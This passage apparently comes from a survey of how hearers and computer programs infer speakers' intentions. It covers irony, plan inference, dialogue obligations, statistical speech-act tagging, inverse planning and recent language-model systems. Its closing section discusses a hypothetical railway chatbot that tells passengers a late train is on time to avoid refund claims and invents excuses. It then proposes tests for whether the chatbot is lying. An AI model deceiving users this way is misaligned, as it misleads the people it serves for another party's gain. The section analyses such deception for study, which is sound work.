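When a language model has to supply that input, it makes mistakes in both directions. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 50 short scenarios, half ironic and half literal, each with four possible meanings. In one, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral gave a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the pupil is smart. On average, it gave the right meaning a probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenarios and 0.95 in the literal ones.

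Their best version, which first asks the model which strategy S is using and then interprets the remark accordingly, raised the average probability of the right meaning above 0.8 in ironic scenarios but lowered it to 0.77 in literal ones. The model now inferred nonliteral strategies too readily, giving the literal strategy an average probability of only 0.55 when S was speaking literally. This matters because most remarks are literal. Gibbs found that about 8% of conversational turns among friends were ironic. At that rate, the adjusted method would give the right meaning an average probability of about 0.78, compared with about 0.91 for the original. ViewGen avoids the error in principle, because it looks for irony only after finding a conflict with what S believes.

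*Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) compared models' explanations of ironic posts with intended meanings supplied for the posts, and the scores varied widely from post to post. The paper attributes this variation to missing irony markers and too little context. A plan-based theory would predict that missing context causes difficulty, since a reader who doesn't know what the writer believes can't distinguish irony from a lie or a mistake. The measure may also have contributed to the variation, because it scored similarity between sentences, and "the service was good" is very similar to "the service was bad" despite having the opposite meaning.

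These results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, because published tests of irony have mostly used small or old ones. Even *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), which gave 211 undergraduates and six models the same 9,600 sentence-question pairs, used GPT-4 and open models with at most 31 billion parameters. A harder test for any model would keep the remark fixed and change only what S thinks H knows, so that the same words are a lie in one version and a joke in the other.

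## Building systems that infer intentions

Allen's railway clerk program worked in a narrow setting and relied on passengers knowing how trains and gates work. Later researchers had to change the theory to build programs that could handle less predictable speakers.

### Too many plans and too many beliefs

McRoy and Hirst complained in *Abductive Explanation of Dialogue Misunderstandings* (1993) that earlier plan-based programs allowed a hearer to infer an enormous number of goals from a few words. For example, the hearer may take a yes/no question as a plain question, a request, a warning, a test, an insult or a challenge.

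Their remedy was to rely on what people normally say next. Their program lists the acts that each form of words can perform, the beliefs and intentions each act conventionally expresses, and the replies it normally receives. H keeps an interpretation until something unexpected happens, and then looks for a misunderstanding that would explain it.

In their example, a mother asks Russ whether he knows who is going to a meeting. Russ takes this as the lead-in to an announcement and says "Who?" She says she doesn't know. Someone with an announcement would know, so Russ realizes that she wants an answer, and names the people he expects to go. Russ first takes the question as an offer to tell him something, which is the use of "Do you know the secret?" that Perrault and Allen could not derive. McRoy and Hirst can handle it only because their list includes it, so a program of this kind misses any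 use that its author didn't think of.

Assuming that speakers are sincere also reduces the number of candidates. *Cooperation and sincerity* (2006), part of a thesis on planning dialogue, makes this assumption for a computer assistant that shares all its user's preferences. Neither party has much reason to mislead the other, so H can ignore every plan that involves a lie. The exception is a white lie, such as saying that it is cold to get someone to close the window. The thesis suggests giving the planner both a sincere and an insincere version of each rule for informing, but this brings back the extra candidates.

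The idealized logic of belief causes a different problem, because its agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Anyone who believes every line of a timetable also believes which combination of trains is fastest, so a clerk who reasoned with this logic would conclude that a passenger holding a timetable never needs advice about connections. In *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, David Traum accepts this idealization in a theory about agents but not in the reasoning of an agent with limited resources. He reports that Bretier and Sadek avoided it in a spoken dialogue system by using a reasoner that draws only the inferences that matter for dialogue. This worked for simple inquiries, but Traum doubts whether it would be enough for two people solving a problem together.

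### Speakers whose plans rest on mistakes

Perrault and Allen let S and H disagree about facts, such as which gate a train leaves from, but not about how actions work. Allen's program attributed a single set of operators to both parties. Martha Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), asked whose beliefs the precondition–action rule depends on. If only H believes that something is a precondition of an action, H has no reason to think that S was reasoning that way, and if only S believes it, H needs some way to find out.

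Pollack followed the philosopher Michael Bratman in distinguishing plans as abstract recipes for achieving a result from plans as states of mind. Someone who intends to phone the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan in the second sense, even if Kathy has already gone home and the call will fail.

Pollack holds that for S to have a plan to achieve a goal through a set of actions, S must believe that S can do each action, that the actions together will achieve the goal, and that each plays a part. S must also intend to do each action as a way of achieving the goal, with each playing its part. A plan is invalid if any of these beliefs is false.

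In Pollack's main example, S wants to stop Tom from reading S's mail file, and asks H how to set the file so that only faculty members can read it. H's best answer depends on which of S's beliefs H shares:

| What H believes | H's view of S's plan | A helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| S is right about everything | valid | the command |
| the system has no such setting | S can't carry it out | there is no such setting, but a password-protected directory would keep Tom out |
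| the setting exists, but Tom is the system manager, who can read any file | S can carry it out, but it won't work ("ill-formed") | the command, with a warning that it won't stop Tom |
| S knows that Tom is on the faculty | incoherent | "Huh?" |

The plans in the last two rows both fail, but H understands only one of them. To distinguish them, Pollack requires H to find a further belief that explains why S expects the plan to work. If Tom is the system manager, S may believe that the setting keeps out everyone who isn't on the faculty and that Tom isn't on the faculty. If S knows that Tom is on the faculty, H can't find such a belief.

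H finds these explanations by starting from H's own rule, that the setting keeps out everyone except the faculty and the system manager. S may know this rule but not Tom's job, in which case H should say that Tom is the manager. Or S may have a simpler version of the rule with no exception for managers, in which case H should say that the setting doesn't apply to managers. Pollack's program SPIRIT could give both answers, though it covered only a few examples. It also always assumed that its own beliefs were correct, so it could not learn from S.

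### Answering out of obligation

A stranger asks H "Do you have the time?" On the plan-based account, H recognizes the stranger's goal, adopts it to be cooperative, and plans an answer. Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994), objected that H will reply even if H doesn't care whether the stranger finds out the time. People also reply when they don't know the answer, or when they would prefer the other person not to know it. Allen had helped create the plan-based account, so he was partly criticizing his own earlier work.

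Traum and Allen proposed that speech acts create obligations under social rules that people learn as they grow up:

| Event | Obligation |
|---|---|
| S asks a question | H must answer it |
| S requests an action | H must accept or reject the request and let S know which |
| S promises an action, or accepts a request for one | S must do it |
| H doesn't understand S | H must try to repair the problem |

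An obligation limits what H may do but leaves H some choice. A politician at a press conference has to respond to a question but may plan a response that reveals nothing. H can also break an obligation and accept the consequences.

Traum and Allen built this into TRAINS, a system that helped users plan rail freight. It dealt with its obligations first. Then, if it was its turn to speak, it said whatever it already intended to say, checked that both sides had understood each other, and considered the user's proposals. It pursued its own goals only after all this was done. The system could therefore answer a question without first deriving a goal of answering it.

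Traum and Allen give a counterexample to the reply, open to a defender of the plan-based theory, that obligations are just a special kind of goal, such as the goal of not being rude. A child has to apologize for hitting her younger brother and doesn't want to. She may want to avoid punishment, which would explain why she apologizes. But if she refuses, others can hold her to account, which they could not do if she had merely lacked a goal.

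Obligations alone can't account for indirect requests either. "Do you have the time?" is a yes/no question in form, and the rule for such questions requires only a yes or no. H has to recognize the request for the time before the right obligation applies, so H still needs plan inference or a convention about wording. Traum and Allen kept plans partly for this reason, and described their theory as adding to the plan-based model. TRAINS interpreted "We better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 AM" as both a statement and an indirect suggestion.

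Other combinations put the social rules in different places. McRoy and Hirst treat Gricean intentions as part of the conventions, so H knows from the conventions which intentions an act expresses. Allwood's theory in *Obligations and Options in Dialogue* (1994) gives speakers obligations too. In Traum's summary, someone who asks for information is obliged to want it and to believe that the hearer can provide it. These are Searle's sincerity conditions restated as duties, so a liar breaks an obligation to H as well as misinforming H.

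Obligations also fill a gap in the Toronto theory's account of promises. A promise commits S to an action, and S stays committed even after no longer wanting to do it.

### Labelling speech acts from words and context

All these programs needed operators, rules and facts written by hand for each subject. Speech recognition researchers instead trained statistical models on conversations in which people had labelled every utterance with its speech act.

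The best-known example is Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000). Eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers, about 205,000 utterances, with 42 labels such as "statement", "yes/no question" and "apology". Given the words W of a conversation, the model looks for the sequence of labels D that makes this product largest:

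P(D) × P(W | D)

P(D) is the probability of the sequence of labels. For example, a yes answer often follows a yes/no question. P(W | D) is the probability of the words given the labels. "Yeah" is common both as an answer and as a "backchannel", a sound that encourages the other person to go on, so the words alone don't determine the label. P(D) makes an answer more likely after "Do you go to college?" and a backchannel more likely after a long statement. When the model has a recording, it also uses pitch, timing and loudness.

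The model labelled 71% of utterances correctly from an accurate transcript and 65% from the output of a speech recognizer. Always guessing "statement" would have scored 35%, and human labellers agreed with each other 84% of the time. These are good results for unrestricted conversation, which no plan-based program of the time could handle. The method also covers unfinished sentences and backchannels, which the plan-based theories ignored.

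The labelling makes the model's task somewhat easier. Stolcke and colleagues preferred categories that differ in wording or grammar, because these help a speech recognizer, and human labellers had already divided the speech into utterances. Statements, opinions and backchannels made up more than two thirds of the data and requests for action only 0.4%, so an overall score is weak evidence of how well the model recognizes requests.

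A label also isn't enough for H to decide what to do next. The clerk who answers "At 6:15 at Gate 7" has to know that the passenger wants to board the train, and the label "question" doesn't include this. A lie, a sincere mistake and an ironic remark would all normally get the label "statement". Stolcke and colleagues themselves say that labelling is not dialogue understanding in any deep sense. In the lecture course *Language Technology II*, Kruijff-Korbayová (2014) traces the method to the idiom theory of indirect requests, which links forms directly to acts. The method should therefore do well with "Can you...?" and badly with a new hint.

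*Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (2020) used questions from labelled conversations about practical tasks to work out formal rules for when a question is a request for information and when it is a request for action. This approach keeps the advantage of starting from real speech, but people again have to write the rules.

### Inferring a goal with probabilities

A probabilistic model supplies the amounts that Perrault and Allen's heuristics for rating plans left unspecified. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's version, inverse planning, assumes that people act more or less rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs. It uses a planner to predict how likely each action would be under each goal, then applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of each goal after an action.

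Rational Speech Act models apply the same idea to words. S chooses an utterance by considering how a hearer would interpret it, and H interprets it by considering why S chose it. Kao and Goodman's model of irony is one of these models.

Suppose S runs up to H with a suitcase and asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" S may want to know the departure time, or may only be checking that H knows it, as a parent might when leaving a child at the station. At first, H has no idea which.

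S is more likely to run up with a suitcase if S wants to know the time. If the probability is, for example, 0.4 with that goal and 0.1 without it, then seeing S run up with a suitcase raises the probability that S has the goal from 0.5 to 0.8 under inverse planning.

To take S's wording into account, H considers what else S could have said. "When does the train leave?" suits only an S who wants the departure time, while "Do you know when the train leaves?" also suits an S who is only checking whether H knows it. A literal-minded hearer with no other clues would therefore be certain of S's goal after the direct question, and would give each goal a probability of 0.5 after the indirect one. If S chooses each question in proportion to the probability this hearer would then give S's real goal, an S who wants the departure time asks the direct question with probability 2/3, and an S who is only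 checking always asks the indirect one.

| | S wants the time | S is only checking |
|---|---|---|
| H's starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of running up with a suitcase | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| H's probability after seeing this | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of then saying "Do you know...?" | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| H's probability after hearing it | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the last step, H compares 0.80 × 0.33 with 0.20 × 1.00. A request is still the better guess, but only because of the suitcase. S's words make a request less likely, since S could have asked directly. This reverses Perrault and Allen's preference for hearing a request wherever possible.

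The calculation leaves out politeness. If people who want the time from a stranger use the indirect form in 90% of cases, the final probability that S wants the time rises to 0.78. A probabilistic hearer therefore also has to know how people normally phrase requests, and the model doesn't explain where these habits come from.

### Liars and lie detectors

The same arithmetic can describe a hearer who suspects a lie. Suppose S knows whether the train is on time and tells H that it is. Before S speaks, H thinks the train is equally likely to be on time or late. H also thinks there is a 0.2 chance that S wants H's company on the platform and would say "on time" in either case, and that otherwise S tells the truth.

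| | Probability before S speaks | Chance that S says "on time" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| late | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

H should believe S with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which leaves a 0.17 chance that S is lying. If H has seen an empty track and already thinks the train is 90% likely to be late, the chance of a lie rises to 0.64. Perrault's default rules could only allow or block the inference from S's words to S's belief, but here H's trust varies with the evidence.

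A clever liar can anticipate H's calculation. If S knows that H has seen the track, S may do better to say that the train is ten minutes late, since H is more likely to believe a smaller lie. H can allow for this too, and the reasoning can continue for as many rounds as each thinks the other can manage.

*AutoToM* (2025), a method that uses a language model to estimate such probabilities, models lying more simply. When a speaker's goal is to hinder others, it instructs the language model to treat an utterance as likely if it differs from the speaker's belief and unlikely if it matches. An H who followed this rule and was sure that S was hostile would conclude from "The train is on time" that the train is late. S could then mislead H by telling the truth. The liar in the calculation above says "on time" whatever the facts, so an H who was sure of S's motive would learn nothing from the remark.

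*Cooperation and sincerity* considers the extreme case, in which S's gain is always H's loss. S then never benefits from speaking, because speech can only reveal something about S's state of mind. This is why poker players say as little as they can. Lying benefits S only when H has some reason to trust S.

### Following ambiguous instructions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a working assistant of this kind, called CLIPS. In one of its test settings, a person S and a robot H move around a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. S wants one of the gems, and H doesn't know which. S takes some steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. CLIPS interprets this as follows:

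1. For each gem, it works out how S and H could best cooperate to get it.
2. It predicts what S would do and say under each of these joint plans. It assumes that S would mention only a few important actions from the plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely S's actual words would be as a way of asking for those actions.
3. It updates the probability of each gem from S's steps and words together.
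4. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the gems that S might want.

The division of labour resembles Hinkelman and Allen's. The language model identifies "Can you...?" as a way of asking for something, and the planner works out which key S needs. CLIPS can also do more than S asks. If S asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem S probably wants, CLIPS fetches both.

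Earlier programs of this type could draw wrong conclusions by treating their own behaviour as evidence about what S wants. If the assistant has stood still so far, such a program may infer that S must want a gem that S can get without help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on what S does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 grid problems and compared it with 100 people, each of whom judged 15 of them:

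| | Probability given to the right gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with people's guesses about the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Literal interpretation of the words | – | 0.65 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The table shows the more efficient of the two literal interpreters tested. In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In one of these problems, S puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, and H has to infer that S wants three of each.

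In the tests, words and actions together were clearly more informative than either alone, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose problems that varied how much the words and the actions each revealed. GPT-4V did barely better than a random guess among four gems, but that is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable.

CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which would take too long in a less restricted setting. It also can't ask S a question, as the 1980 railway clerk program could when it was unsure which Windsor train a passenger meant. And it assumes that S is cooperative and sincere, so it would look for a helpful plan behind a lie.

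### Language models in place of operators

Work since 2025 has often kept the form of plan inference but replaced handwritten operators with a language model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person who sees the target from another side. The robot has to infer what the person is trying to build. For each possible target, a language model lists the actions the person would plausibly take and compares them with what the person has done. The robot revises its estimate after each placement, removal or message.

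Using a language model's list saves a great deal of programming, but unlike the predictions of the planner in CLIPS, the list is not guaranteed to be roughly rational for the given goal.

Another approach drops the calculation. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) gives language-model agents a task with incomplete and ambiguous instructions, and classifies the instructions by Grice's maxims of conversation. An ambiguous instruction, for example, violates the maxim of manner. The paper's agent, Tomcat, sees a few worked examples and then reasons about the instruction in ordinary language. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), Tomcat matched human participants on this task. The same paper notes that Tomcat and CLIPS both resolve ambiguity using only the instructions and actions they already have.

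It is hard to tell whether a system infers the speaker's intention or recognizes a familiar kind of sentence. The same question arises with indirect requests and irony. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) places characters in a simulated world and gives one of them an utterance that can be interpreted directly or indirectly. The character's next action shows which interpretation the model adopted. This is a better test than a multiple-choice question because there are no answer options to give the meaning away.

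The old problem of too many candidates remains. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey of agents that communicate with one another, describes one solution, in which H keeps a single simple picture of the other agent's beliefs and switches to another only when the agent does something surprising. Schmidt's participants seem to have done much the same, giving one answer and replacing it when a later action didn't fit.

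### Can a language model lie?

Suppose a railway's chatbot, built on a language model, tells a passenger that a train is on time when it is an hour late. By Sakama and colleagues' definitions, this is a lie only if the chatbot believes the train is late and wants the passenger to believe otherwise. If its information was out of date, it was at most mistaken. If it had no information and produced a plausible answer, the statement is closer to bullshit. The case is difficult if the chatbot had information about the delay and the false answer served some purpose, such as avoiding refund claims.

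There is a case for calling the chatbot's false statement a lie. Plan-based theories describe what beliefs and wants do, but leave open what they are made of. An agent relies on its beliefs when choosing actions, and chooses those actions to achieve what it wants. The Toronto group described its own programs in these terms. If the chatbot tells railway staff that the train is late, and books a later taxi for a passenger arriving on it, then in this sense it believes the train is late. If it also invents an explanation when the passenger mentions the empty track, and starts telling the truth once refunds are no longer available, it shows the kind of commitment that Cohen and Levesque require of an intention.

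**The case against.** Training on human writing makes language models good at producing what a person would say in a given situation, including what a dishonest clerk would say. Pollack distinguishes a plan as a recipe from a plan as a state of mind, and a model can write out a recipe for deceiving someone without being in the state of mind that would make the plan its own. Models may also answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which makes it doubtful that they have one settled belief about the train. People are inconsistent too, but usually less so about something they have just been told.

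Inverse planning assumes that the observed agent has goals and infers only which ones, so it can't show by itself whether the agent has any. It will find a most likely goal even for something that has none. To test the assumption, H has to consider the possibility that there is no plan.

A railway chatbot might say "on time" 90% of the time out of habit, whatever it has read, or it might lie to avoid refunds and say "on time" every time. Hearing "on time" once barely helps to distinguish the two, since it changes the odds by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the railway then abolishes refunds, the habitual chatbot would still admit that a late train is late only 10% of the time. If the lying one, with nothing left to gain, would admit it 90% of the time, hearing the chatbot admit the next delay increases the odds in favour of a plan ninefold.

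These experiments can show that a model's false statements depend on what it has read, what the hearer knows and what the statement would achieve. A model that passed them all would have a liar's beliefs and wants in the only sense the theory gives those words. One could object that the model is playing a dishonest character, since Searle excluded speakers who are acting. But an actor's audience normally knows it is watching a play, whereas the passenger doesn't know that the model is playing a character.
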